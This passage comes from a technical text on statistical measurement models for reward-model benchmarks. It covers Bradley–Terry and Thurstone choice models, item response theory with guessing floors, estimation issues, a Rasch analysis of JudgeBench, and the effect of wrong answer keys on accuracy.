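Sun and colleagues proved that, as preference records accumulate, the network's predicted probabilities can approach the true ones, and its reward differences can approach the true differences. The rewards themselves can be determined only up to an added constant. The bound on the error in the differences has p(1 − p) in its denominator, where p is a preference probability. This product is about 25 times smaller at 99% than at 50%, so the guarantee is weak for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

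The proof assumes that a fixed numerical representation of the text contains everything relevant to its quality, that true reward varies smoothly with this representation, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. It also assumes the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which each response has one true utility, annotators add their own biases, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and annotator. This last assumption is doubtful because it implies that a given quality gap produces the same level of agreement on a poem as on an arithmetic problem.

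Sun and colleagues also argue that developers do not need the Bradley–Terry model, since choosing the best response requires only the right order. They compared it with ordinary classifiers that learn to predict whether a response wins without using the response it was compared with. In more than 12,000 training runs, judged by best-of-500 sampling, the classifiers generally did better, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from other reward models instead of human annotators, with simulated errors that followed a logistic curve. The experiments therefore compare training methods and do not test whether human choices follow that curve. The argument that only order matters also applies better to best-of-N sampling than to reinforcement learning.

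### The probability for a single triplet

Thurstone's reasoning also works with the reward model as the judge. Suppose that reward model m scores a response as k_m times its quality, plus noise with standard deviation s_m. The number k_m is how far the score rises when quality rises by one unit. If d_i is the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses in triplet i, then

margin = k_m d_i + (noise in the chosen score − noise in the rejected score).

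If the two noise terms are independent and normal, their difference has standard deviation √2 s_m. The ranking matches the answer key when the margin is positive, so

P(correct) = Φ( k_m d_i / (√2 s_m) ).

A scalar reward model gives a response the same score every time, so "noise" here means error that varies from response to response, such as extra reward for a phrase that happened to be common in the chosen training responses. The probability is then the share of correct rankings across many triplets with the same quality gap. A generative judge may also give different verdicts when it judges the same pair again.

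Errors that affect both responses equally cancel out. If a reward model scores everything about chemistry too high, both responses to a chemistry prompt gain equally and the margin stays the same. The correlation r in Thurstone's formula accounts for this shared error. A model that would rank 76% of triplets correctly if the two noise terms were independent ranks 84% correctly if their correlation is 0.5.

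We can write the ability of the reward model as a_m = k_m / (√2 s_m), which gives

P(correct) = Φ( a_m d_i ).

Ability, k_m, multiplies the quality gap. If a reward model's scores are unrelated to quality, k_m is zero and it ranks 50% of triplets correctly, however obvious the better response is. Its accuracy falls below 50% only if k_m is negative, which means it tends to score worse responses higher. Most item response models, such as the Rasch model in the next section, instead subtract an item's difficulty from ability. Without an added floor, their predicted probability of a correct answer falls towards 0% as ability falls.

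Two triplets with quality gaps of 2 and 0.5 show the difference. A reward model with an ability of 1 ranks them correctly with probabilities of 98% and 69%. At zero ability both probabilities are 50%, and at −1 they are 2% and 31%. So a wider quality gap makes a triplet easier for a good reward model but harder for one that prefers bad responses. If the multiplicative model is right, the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed labels should do worst on the triplets with the widest quality gaps.

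When reward models have positive ability and triplets have a correct answer key, multiplying the two scores is more like subtracting them than it looks. The product a_m d_i equals e^(log a_m + log d_i), so it depends on a sum of one term for the reward model and one for the triplet. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement theory, explains that such an additive structure requires reward models to keep the same order of success probabilities on every item. The multiplicative model meets this requirement under these conditions. It differs from the Rasch model in the shape of its curve, which here runs from 50% to 100%.

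### GLAD has the same form

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), arrived at nearly the same formula for people labelling images. They wanted to combine labels from workers of unknown skill, for example on whether a smile was genuine. In their model, GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), the chance that labeller i gives image j the correct label is

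P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ)).

Here αᵢ is the labeller's ability, which can be negative, and βⱼ is a positive number that is larger for easier images. If the reward model is the labeller and the triplet is the image, βⱼ corresponds to the quality gap. The formula then matches the one derived above, except that it uses a logistic curve and a different unit. GLAD also estimates the correct labels, which makes it useful for finding errors in an answer key. The formula still applies when the benchmark supplies the key.

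The probability depends only on the product of ability and gap. Doubling every ability and halving every gap leaves every probability unchanged, so the unit is arbitrary, but zero ability always means guessing. Under this measurement model, it therefore makes sense to call one reward model twice as able as another, meaning that it does as well on a given quality gap as the other does on a gap twice as wide.

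*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) criticises GLAD because ability and difficulty change only the slope of the curve, whereas in standard item response models they shift it. The paper recommends trying the standard models for inferring labels so that the parameters keep their usual meaning. But for a choice between two responses, noisy scores produce exactly this change in slope. Systematic preferences are a bigger problem for the formula. A reward model that favours long responses adds a roughly constant amount to the margin whenever the chosen response is longer. Even with zero ability, it would then get more than half of those triplets right, and fewer than half of the triplets where the rejected response is longer.

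### From two responses to four

GLAD does not extend well to best-of-four items. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) describes a version for K options that keeps the same formula for the correct option and divides the remaining probability equally among the others. On the hardest items, the chance of a correct answer then falls only to 50%, although a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time.

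Luce's choice rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959, avoids this problem. It makes the probability of choosing an option equal to its share of the total strength of all the options. For a best-of-four item with rewards r,

P(correct) = e^(r_chosen) / ( e^(r_chosen) + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) ),

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ belong to the wrong responses. Equal rewards give 25%, and with a single wrong response the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. It also follows from a noise model. If the noise in each score is independent and has a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape, the option with the highest noisy score wins with exactly this probability.

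With normal noise there is no such simple formula. The chosen response has to beat all three wrong ones at once, so the calculation goes through every value z that the noise in its own score could take:

P(correct) = ∫ φ(z) Φ(z + k_m d₁/s_m) Φ(z + k_m d₂/s_m) Φ(z + k_m d₃/s_m) dz,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the quality gaps to the three wrong responses.

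Suppose the chosen response's expected score exceeds each wrong response's by one standard deviation of the noise. On a pair, the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(1/√2), or 76%. On a best-of-four item, the integral gives 55%. The three comparisons share the chosen response's score, so if it is high enough to beat one wrong response, it is more likely to beat the others. The probability is therefore higher than the 44% obtained by cubing 76%, which treats the comparisons as independent.

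| Separation (standard deviations of noise) | Pair, normal noise | Best-of-four, normal noise | Best-of-four, Luce's rule with the same pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 39% | 37% |
| 1 | 76% | 55% | 51% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 95% |

Two curves that are almost identical on pairs can therefore differ by up to about four points on best-of-four items. An analyst who predicts results on one format from results on the other has to choose between the curves.

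The calculation also improves on the earlier estimate of how INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scores 95.1% on RewardBench, would score on equally difficult best-of-four items. The earlier estimate was 92.7%, assuming that the model either identifies the correct response or picks at random. With normal noise and the same quality gap throughout, the prediction is 88.4%. A mixture of wide and narrow gaps gives a figure between the two. The change of format therefore explains roughly 2 to 7 points of the model's 18.6-point drop on RewardBench 2, and harder material must account for most of the drop.

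### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Luce's rule implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever other options are available. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows why this fails for text. Suppose that half of all people prefer dogs to cats and the other half prefer cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people split evenly between the two words. If "feline" is added, Luce's rule with equal rewards gives each word a probability of one third. But "feline" means the same as "cat", so the half who prefer dogs should still choose "dog", leaving a quarter each for "cat" and "feline".

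Xu and colleagues tested the effect on reward model training with a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, looking for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, so it chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases. They then trained reward models on 800 of these choices. A reward model trained on choices between one answer from each language model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. Accuracy on the same kind of test pair fell below 50% when each training choice was among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

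The three GPT-4 answers split the majority's votes, so each got about 23%, while the lone GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. To reproduce these shares under Luce's rule, the reward model has to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher than each GPT-4 answer by log(30/23.3), or about 0.25. The experiment shows that a preference model that is harmless with pairs can still give the wrong order when trained on longer lists. Because it used one prompt and simulated annotators, it does not show how often this happens in practice.

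The same assumption affects best-of-four tests. If two of the wrong responses are copies of each other, a scalar reward model gives them the same score, so the chosen response in effect has to outscore only two responses. With normal noise and a separation of one standard deviation, the probability of success is then 63%, compared with 55% for three different wrong responses. Near-copies would have a similar but smaller effect. This may matter for the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, because one language model wrote all four responses to each prompt and may have repeated its mistakes.

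### Preferences that go round in a circle

Preferences are intransitive when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent this, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Stanford AIMS Lab notes more generally that numbers can represent an order only if that order is transitive, as the order of numbers is.

A group can have intransitive preferences even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. In a vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three responses the same strength and predicts 50% for each pair, although the winner of each pair got 67% of the votes. If a benchmark used all three pairs as triplets, with the majority's choice as the answer key, no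 scalar reward model could get more than two right. A generative judge that compares responses directly could get all three right, because it does not have to give each response a single score.

Most benchmarks would not reveal such a cycle, since they seldom compare every pair in a set of responses. The Bradley–Terry model requires more than a transitive order. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 75%, the model requires A to beat C in 90%, because the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. Thurstone's Case V requires 91%. Researchers could check this prediction on a benchmark with several votes on each of the three pairs.

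### What the margin adds, and why its raw size is not comparable

Marking a ranking only as right or wrong discards information about how strongly the reward model separates the responses. Suppose the margins are normally distributed and all triplets have the same quality gap. Right-or-wrong marks then contain about 64% as much information about the reward model's ability as the margins do when its accuracy is near 50%, and about 40% as much when its accuracy is near 98%.

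*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that a reward model's margins can shrink much more than its accuracy. Wu trained reward models on preference records after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of them. The average margin shrank steadily as the share of swapped records grew. Swapping 16% of the records halved the margin for an 86-million-parameter model, and swapping 33% halved it for a 2-billion-parameter model. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

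Margins can shrink without the rankings getting worse. If 90% of people prefer a response and 10% of the labels are then swapped at random, 82% of the labels will favour it. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these labels correctly will have a margin of 1.5 instead of 2.2, but will keep the same order. Stronger evidence of damage is that 11% of the reward model's preferences flipped at this level of corruption. Accuracy barely changed because nearly as many wrong rankings became right as right ones became wrong.

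Raw margins are no better for comparing two reward models. Take a triplet with a quality gap of 1. Reward model A has k = 2 and noise of 1, so its average margin is 2 and it ranks 92% of such triplets correctly. Reward model B has k = 20 and noise of 20. Its average margin is ten times as large, but it ranks only 76% correctly. Ability depends on the ratio of k to the noise, which can't be determined from the margin alone. The implicit rewards of DPO models are a clear example, because the constant β multiplies every margin. Scoring the same trained policy with twice the β doubles all its margins without changing any rankings.

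Even margins from the same reward model are comparable only if equal score differences mean equal quality differences. Suppose the model scores three responses 0, 2 and 3, so the first gap is larger than the second. Squaring the scores gives 0, 4 and 9, which preserves their order but makes the second gap larger. If only the order of the scores has meaning, the sizes of the gaps can't be meaningfully compared.

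In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) propose the Pearson distance correlation. Across random pairs of items, it correlates the absolute difference in the reward model's scores with the absolute difference in true utility. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the result. A value of 1 means the reward model has learned the relative distances perfectly, and 0 means it has learned nothing about them. Because the measure ignores which item scores higher, it complements accuracy but cannot replace it. It also requires the true utilities, which real preference data do not contain, so researchers can calculate it exactly only on synthetic data. Right-or-wrong marks require only an answer key, and they are available even for generative judges that give no scores.

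## Item response models for right-or-wrong rankings

Item response theory is a family of models for right-or-wrong marks. Each model gives the probability that a test-taker, here a reward model, answers an item correctly, based on the test-taker's ability and the item's parameters. The models assume local independence, which means that among reward models of equal ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. Georg Rasch published the simplest item response model in 1960. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, credit Birnbaum with the versions that have two or three parameters per item, which he set out in *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968).

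### Difficulty, discrimination and floor

With θ_m for the ability of reward model m and b_i for the difficulty of triplet i, the Rasch model is

P(correct) = logistic( θ_m − b_i ).

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a_i for each item, and the three-parameter model adds a floor c_i as well:

P(correct) = logistic( a_i (θ_m − b_i) ),

P(correct) = c_i + (1 − c_i) logistic( a_i (θ_m − b_i) ).

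In the first two models, a triplet's difficulty is the ability at which a reward model has a 50% chance of ranking it correctly. The triangle triplet from the first section would be more difficult if its wrong response made a subtler mistake than claiming that 80° is more than 90°.

Discrimination, a_i, is how sharply the probability rises around that point. A reward model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time if a_i is 2 and 62% of the time if a_i is 0.5. Discrimination might be high for a triplet with a checkable error and low for one whose two chat replies differ mainly in tone.

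The floor is the probability of success at very low ability. (A four-parameter model also allows a ceiling below 100%, which helps when answer keys contain mistakes.)

### Why pairs need a floor of one half

The Rasch and two-parameter curves fall to 0% as ability falls, although a reward model that can't tell two responses apart still ranks half of all pairs correctly. Fixing the floor at 1/2 for pairs and 1/4 for best-of-four items corrects this. With a discrimination of 1, the probabilities are:

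| Ability minus difficulty | No floor | Floor of 1/2 | Floor of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 51% | 26% |
| −2 | 12% | 56% | 34% |
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 2 | 88% | 94% | 91% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Birnbaum explained the floor by supposing that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses, so a question with five options would have a floor of 1/5. He added that the formula may fit even if this account of guessing is wrong.

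The floor changes the distances between reward models. For pairs of equal difficulty and no floor, a rise in accuracy from 52% to 60% corresponds to 0.33 units of ability, and a rise from 90% to 95% corresponds to 0.75. With a floor of 1/2, the first rise corresponds to 1.79 units and the second to 0.81. An analyst who leaves out the floor would therefore wrongly conclude that the second improvement was larger.

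Leaving out the floor also distorts the item parameters. If a triplet is so hard that every reward model guesses and half get it right, the Rasch model would give it a medium difficulty. It would then predict an 88% chance of a correct ranking for a reward model two units above that difficulty. The two-parameter model could fit the results by setting discrimination to zero, which would make a very hard triplet look worthless. A model with the floor would give the triplet a very high difficulty.

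An analyst could estimate each item's floor instead of fixing it, but the data contain little information about the floor because few reward models perform near chance level. *On Interpreting the Model Parameters for the Three Parameter Logistic Model* (2009) describes a deeper problem: two researchers can fit the Rasch model and the three-parameter model to the same data and get equivalent models with very different interpretations.

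For example, suppose one item has e^b = 2 and a floor of 1/2, and another has e^b = 4 and a floor of 1/4. If both discriminations are 1, a reward model with e^θ = 2 succeeds on them 75% and 50% of the time. A Rasch model without floors gives the same two probabilities if e^θ is 3 and the values of e^b are 1 and 3. Adding 1 to every e^θ and subtracting 1 from every e^b converts the model with floors into the Rasch model for all reward models. Fixing every floor at 1/2 prevents this conversion unless all the triplets are equally difficult.

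A fixed floor is an assumption that systematic preferences can violate. UltraRM-13b ranked the responses correctly for only 18% of the dangerous requests in RewardBench, which no ability value can produce under a floor of 1/2. Results well below the floor suggest that something other than lack of ability is affecting the rankings, such as a preference for complying with requests.

### The same formula as Bradley–Terry, with a different meaning

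The Rasch and Bradley–Terry models both apply the logistic curve to the difference between two numbers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the numbers are the strengths of two competitors from the same pool, such as two chatbots. Each chatbot has one strength, which is used in all its comparisons. In the Rasch model, the numbers are the ability of a reward model and the difficulty of a triplet, which belong to separate groups.

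Stanford AIMS Lab calls the two models formally equivalent, with one chatbot's strength as the ability and its opponent's strength as the difficulty. This is correct for chatbot rankings but not for reward model tests, where both competitors are responses within the item and the test-taker is the reward model judging them.

If each response had a single strength q, the Bradley–Terry model would give

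P(correct) = logistic( q_chosen − q_rejected ).

The difference q_chosen − q_rejected has no term for the reward model, so every reward model would have the same chance of ranking a given pair correctly. Adding an ability θ_m to the difference gives a Rasch model whose difficulty is q_rejected − q_chosen, but this model fails a simple check.

If the answer key marked the other response as correct, the reward model would still choose the same response, so its probabilities of matching the original and reversed keys must add up to 100%. When ability θ is added to the quality gap g, these probabilities are logistic(θ + g) and logistic(θ − g). If θ and g are both 1, they are 88% and 50%, which add up to 138%. The total is 100% only if θ is zero. Adding ability therefore works like a home advantage for whichever response the answer key favours.

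The multiplicative model from the previous section passes this check, because reversing the key only changes the sign of the quality gap. The Rasch model can still describe the marks, but its difficulty parameter summarises the whole triplet under a given answer key, not just the difference in strength between two responses.

The two approaches are more similar when abilities are positive and the key is correct. The multiplicative model then has an additive form, as the previous section showed, so the negative logarithm of the quality gap can serve as a difficulty. The multiplicative model's curve also stays above 50%, like a Rasch curve with a floor of 1/2, which is another reason to prefer the Rasch version with the floor for pairs.

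### What a leaderboard of mean accuracy assumes

A leaderboard reduces each reward model's row of marks to one number. This loses nothing about ability only if the total number of correct rankings is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once we have the total, knowing which items were correct tells us nothing more about ability. In the Rasch model, the probability of a whole row of marks y is

P(row) = exp( θS − Σ y_i b_i ) / Π( 1 + exp(θ − b_i) ),

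where S is the total. Ability interacts with the marks only through S, so the total is sufficient. In the invented response matrix from the first section, reward models B and C each got three items right, so the Rasch model gives them the same ability even though C missed item 3 and got the harder item 5. On a complete response matrix, it also ranks all reward models exactly as accuracy does. What it adds is a scale, a way to compare reward models that took different items, and predictions that can fail.

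Stanford AIMS Lab also proves the converse. If the probability of success depends on ability minus difficulty through one rising curve, and the total score is sufficient for ability, then the curve must be logistic. A leaderboard that treats mean accuracy as a complete summary of ability on items of varying difficulty therefore relies on the Rasch model.

Under the two-parameter model, the sufficient statistic is a weighted total, Σ a_i y_i. Birnbaum illustrated this with two items of discrimination 100 and two of discrimination 1, where the first two almost entirely determine the ranking. He also had evidence that real items differ in discrimination, though less drastically. In five language tests with data from 3,805 examinees, the correlations between item and test scores ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67, even without the most extreme tenth of the items, which was far too much variation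 to be sampling error.

Benchmark makers also weight items. RewardBench 2 gives items on following precise instructions three times the weight of items on staying on topic. Under the two-parameter model, this weighting would be right if the precise-instruction items discriminated three times as sharply, but Malik and colleagues did not choose the weights on that basis.

The floor causes a further problem for mean accuracy. With a floor of 1/2 and a discrimination of 1, the odds of a correct ranking are 1 + 2e^(θ−b). Take an easy triplet with a difficulty of −2 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2, and suppose a reward model gets just one of them right. Without a floor, it is 55 times as likely to be the easy one, whatever the reward model's ability. With the floor, the ratio depends on ability:

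| Ability | How many times as likely the easy triplet is to be the correct one |
|---|---|
| −6 | 1.04 |
| −4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 51 |

A reward model that ranks the hard triplet correctly and the easy one incorrectly probably guessed on the hard one. Getting only the easy one right suggests more ability, although the total score is the same. The total therefore can't be strictly sufficient for ability when triplets vary in difficulty, if the guessing floor is right. For reward models far above chance level, the total loses little information, because the odds of a correct ranking, 1 + 2e^(θ−b), are then close to 2e^(θ−b).

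### Testing for an interval scale

On an interval scale, equal differences have equal meaning, as with degrees Celsius. Stanford AIMS Lab explains how to test whether ability has such a scale without assuming a particular curve. The test uses only the order of the success probabilities.

The order of the judges must be the same on every triplet, and the order of the triplets must be the same for every judge. The invented probabilities below meet both requirements.

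| | Triplet 1 | Triplet 2 | Triplet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 55% | 70% | 75% |
| Judge 2 | 65% | 75% | 88% |
| Judge 3 | 80% | 85% | 95% |

The further requirement, double cancellation, concerns the distances. Judge 1 does better on triplet 2 (70%) than judge 2 does on triplet 1 (65%). If ability and easiness are additive, moving from triplet 1 to triplet 2 must therefore help more than moving from judge 1 to judge 2. Judge 2 also does better on triplet 3 (88%) than judge 3 does on triplet 2 (85%), so moving from triplet 2 to triplet 3 must help more than moving from judge 2 to judge 3. Together, these imply that judge 1 should do better on triplet 3 than judge 3 does on triplet 1, but judge 1 gets 75% and judge 3 gets 80%. No set of abilities and difficulties can therefore reproduce this table through a single rising curve. The judges can still be ranked consistently, but there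 is no common unit for the distances between them.

A model with a fixed floor passes this test, since the probability still depends on ability minus difficulty through one rising curve. The two-parameter model generally fails it, because a given difference in ability produces a larger difference in log-odds on an item with higher discrimination. Followers of Rasch would discard items until a single discrimination fits the rest. Others reply that this loses information, and that the two-parameter scale is good enough for ranking and selection. The second position seems more reasonable for choosing a reward model from a leaderboard, since the choice requires only a ranking.

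To run the test, researchers need the probabilities themselves, and estimating them takes many independent repeats of each item. People remember questions, so their repeated answers wouldn't be independent, but a generative judge that samples its output at random can judge the same triplet any number of times. With 100 repeats per cell, the 5-point violation in the table would have a standard error of about 6 points, and with 1,000 repeats the standard error would be about 2 points.

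Even a clear pass is limited evidence, because researchers can make almost any data pass by deleting enough items, and a benchmark could measure memorisation on a perfect interval scale. The probabilities also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the judge's output is. At low temperatures, most of them will be close to 0% or 100%, leaving little for the test to compare.

### What probability means when the answer never changes

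A scalar reward model gives the same ranking every time, so its accuracy on each triplet over repeated samples is either 0% or 100%. Birnbaum described the item response model that suits this case. As discrimination grows without limit, the curve becomes a step, and the reward model gets every item whose difficulty is below its ability right and every item above it wrong. The invented response matrix cannot fit this pattern, because reward model B gets item 3 right and item 5 wrong, while reward model C does the reverse, so no single order of difficulty works for both.

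An analyst therefore needs probabilities between 0% and 100% that don't come from repeating the test. *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) distinguishes two interpretations of probability in these models. In the "stochastic subject" interpretation, each test-taker responds with some randomness. Sijtsma and Junker explain that a person's result could change on a second attempt because of factors such as well-being and conditions in the room. In the "random sampling" interpretation, the analyst draws test-takers from a population. A probability of 70% then means that 70% of the test-takers with a given ability get the item right, even if each of them would always give the same answer.

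Generative judges can fit the first interpretation. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that language models can give different outputs to identical prompts, even with settings meant to remove randomness. Scalar reward models need either the second interpretation or the one from the previous section, in which the probability is a share of similar triplets. Using probability in this way doesn't require the rankings to be random. *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, an early account of the Rasch model, makes the general point that choosing a probabilistic model does not imply that the events happened by chance.

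The meaning of the floor depends on how the probability is interpreted. If the probability is over a population of reward models, a floor of 1/2 on a triplet means that the weakest models split evenly between its two responses. They may not if the wrong response is longer and most weak models favour longer responses. If the probability is over similar triplets, the floor can hold on average even if a weak model has a firm preference on each one. If it is over a generative judge's repeated answers, the floor need not hold, because the judge can prefer the wrong response in a particular triplet 95% of the time.

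The random sampling interpretation also limits what an ability estimate implies about a single reward model. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that models of differences between people do not apply to processes within one person. Similarly, a curve fitted across 100 reward models does not show the order in which one of them would master the triplets with further training.

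It is also unclear what population the reward models represent. A leaderboard includes only the reward models that developers chose to build and submit, and most of those at the top of RewardBench were closely related. Item difficulties estimated from them therefore partly reflect what that family of models tends to get wrong.

### Estimating abilities and difficulties

The data do not determine the ability scale's starting point or, in the two-parameter model, its unit. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the Rasch probabilities unchanged. In the two-parameter model, doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the discriminations also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts usually fix the scale by giving abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.2 then describes a position relative to the other reward models in the analysis,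 and adding a batch of weak ones could raise it. Abilities from separate analyses are therefore not comparable unless the analyses share reward models or items.

Joint maximum likelihood estimates all the abilities and item parameters together, choosing the values that make the observed marks most probable. It is fast, but Chen and colleagues explain that with a fixed number of items, the item estimates do not converge on the true values however many people take the test, because each new person adds another ability to estimate.

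Reward model benchmarks tend to have the opposite shape, with few test-takers and many items. The Rasch formula treats the two symmetrically, so here joint maximum likelihood can misestimate the abilities. Suppose there are only two reward models, and the first is right on 73% of the triplets where exactly one of them is right. The true difference in ability is 1, but joint maximum likelihood gives 2. The error shrinks as the number of reward models grows.

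For two reward models, there is a simple solution. Under the Rasch model, difficulty cancels out of the ratio

P(first right, second wrong) / P(first wrong, second right) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂).

If only the first reward model is right on 300 triplets and only the second is right on 100, the estimated difference in ability is log 3, or about 1.1. Triplets that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the estimate. Triplet difficulty cancels exactly only if the item response model sets no floor on the probability of a correct ranking.

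Marginal maximum likelihood, now the most common method, assumes that abilities follow a distribution, often a normal one, and averages over it to estimate the item parameters. Abilities are estimated afterwards. This avoids the flaw in joint estimation but treats the reward models as independent draws from a population. With many reward models and many items, marginal and joint estimation give similar results, and Chen and colleagues show that the typical error then shrinks with the square root of whichever number is smaller. In reward model benchmarks, the smaller number is nearly always the number of reward models, so adding another thousand triplets does little to improve the item parameter estimates. An analyst with few reward models can instead assume a distribution for the difficulties and estimate each ability separately.

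Each item's parameters depend on little data. The RewardBench matrix in Stanford's textbook has 149 marks per item, which is not many for estimating a difficulty and a discrimination, and the marks provide less information if the reward models are related. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted four parameters per item using only 12 language models. It reports that its neural network version performed best with all four, but each item's estimates rest on at most 12 marks.

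Constant rows and columns cause a different problem. If a reward model gets every item right, raising its estimated ability always improves the fit, so the estimate goes to infinity. The same happens to the difficulty of an item that every reward model gets right or wrong. Near-constant data can also prevent the software from converging. Qu and colleagues applied mirt, a standard package, to six benchmarks with 2,211 language models, and it failed to converge on the four largest. They developed a faster method that worked on all six, though their proof guarantees only the rank order of the abilities.

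Many response matrices are also incomplete. Chen and colleagues note that both likelihoods can leave out the missing cells, and that the estimates still share a scale if different test-takers answered enough of the same items. Without that overlap, a high accuracy could mean an able reward model or an easy set of items. The reason for the gaps matters too. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding problems, has 88.8% of its cells filled because older language models were tested only on the earlier problems. Newer models tend to be better, so whether a cell is empty is related to ability. Marginal estimation with one ability distribution for all models can then make the newer problems look easier than they are.

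### The Rasch fit to JudgeBench

Stanford's measurement database includes a Rasch analysis of JudgeBench, the benchmark by Tan and colleagues of paired right and wrong answers from GPT-4o. The formula is

P(correct) = logistic( θ − z + c ),

where θ is the judge's ability, z is the item's difficulty and c depends on the testing condition. (This c is not the floor in the three-parameter model.) The analysis uses 2,897 responses from 19 judges on 350 items under four conditions. This covers at most 44% of the possible combinations of judge and item, with about eight responses per item. One judge had the same mark on every item it answered, so its ability estimate has no limit.

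The condition term raises or lowers the log-odds by the same amount for every judge and item under that condition. A value of 0.5 would turn an even chance into 62%. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook lists prompt formats and scoring rules as conditions, but the database does not define JudgeBench's four conditions. The definition matters because the term can be separated from judge and item effects only if both judges and items appear under more than one condition. If each judge appeared under just one, an analyst could raise the condition term c and lower the abilities of the judges under that condition by the same amount without changing any prediction.

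The lab used 80% of the responses for fitting and held out the rest. It reports an AUC of 0.858 on the fitted responses and 0.747 on the held-out ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The drop is a sign of overfitting, which is unsurprising with about six responses per estimated parameter. The held-out AUC is based on about 580 responses, so its standard error is roughly 0.02.

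An AUC of 0.747 shows that a judge's other marks and an item's other marks help predict a missing one, but it is weak evidence for the Rasch model itself. If half the judges passed 80% of the items, the other half passed 40%, and all items were equally difficult, predicting each mark from the judge's pass rate alone would give an AUC of 0.71. The database includes no such baseline for JudgeBench, so we can't tell how much item difficulties contribute.

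The AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so adding a floor to the fitted curve would change the predicted probabilities but not the AUC. JudgeBench in particular needs a check on the floor, because its chance level depends on how a judge guesses. Comparing the predicted and actual pass rates of the weakest judges on the hardest items would be more informative than the AUC.

The held-out responses came from judges and items that also appeared in the fitting data, so the result supports filling gaps in this matrix but not predicting responses for a new judge or a new set of pairs. Andersen's test checks the Rasch model more directly by estimating the item difficulties separately from high-scoring and low-scoring test-takers and checking whether they agree. With 19 judges, each half would supply only about four responses per item, so the test could detect only large departures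 from the model.

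## Wrong and disputed answer keys

All the measurement models so far depend on the answer key being correct, but some keys are wrong. One RewardBench prompt asks for a program that averages the integers in a range and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The chosen program rounds down and the rejected one rounds correctly, so a reward model that prefers the correct program gets a 0. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found this item and hundreds of other doubtful ones by looking at which language models disagree with the key.

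### Wrong keys, tied responses and differing tastes

The answer key for the rounding item is wrong, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses would fix it. In an RM-Bench item, both responses contain the same one-line function and differ only in the explanation around it. Neither response is better, so swapping them would not help, and the benchmark's makers can only remove the item or accept either answer.

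People can also disagree because they want different things. Another RewardBench prompt asks for a creative slogan for an environmental charity, and the answer key ranks a plain slogan above a more poetic one. Many readers would have a firm preference, but they would not all choose the same slogan. The key then reflects one group's taste, and a reward model that matches another group's taste is marked wrong. A benchmark could keep such an item by recording the share of people who chose each response instead of naming one winner.

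### What label errors do to accuracy

Suppose that a share e of the keys to a set of pairs are flipped at random. A reward model with true accuracy p matches the key when it is right and the key is correct, or when both are wrong:

observed accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1 on RewardBench. If we treat that score as a plain accuracy, its true accuracy depends on the error share as follows.

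| Share of keys flipped | True accuracy | Share of its wrong marks that the key caused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 96.0% | 20% |
| 2% | 97.0% | 40% |
| 3% | 98.0% | 60% |
| 4% | 99.0% | 81% |

Near the top of a leaderboard, a small share of wrong answer keys can account for most of the answers marked wrong. The share of randomly flipped labels can't be much above 4.9%, because even a perfect reward model would then be expected to score below 95.1%.

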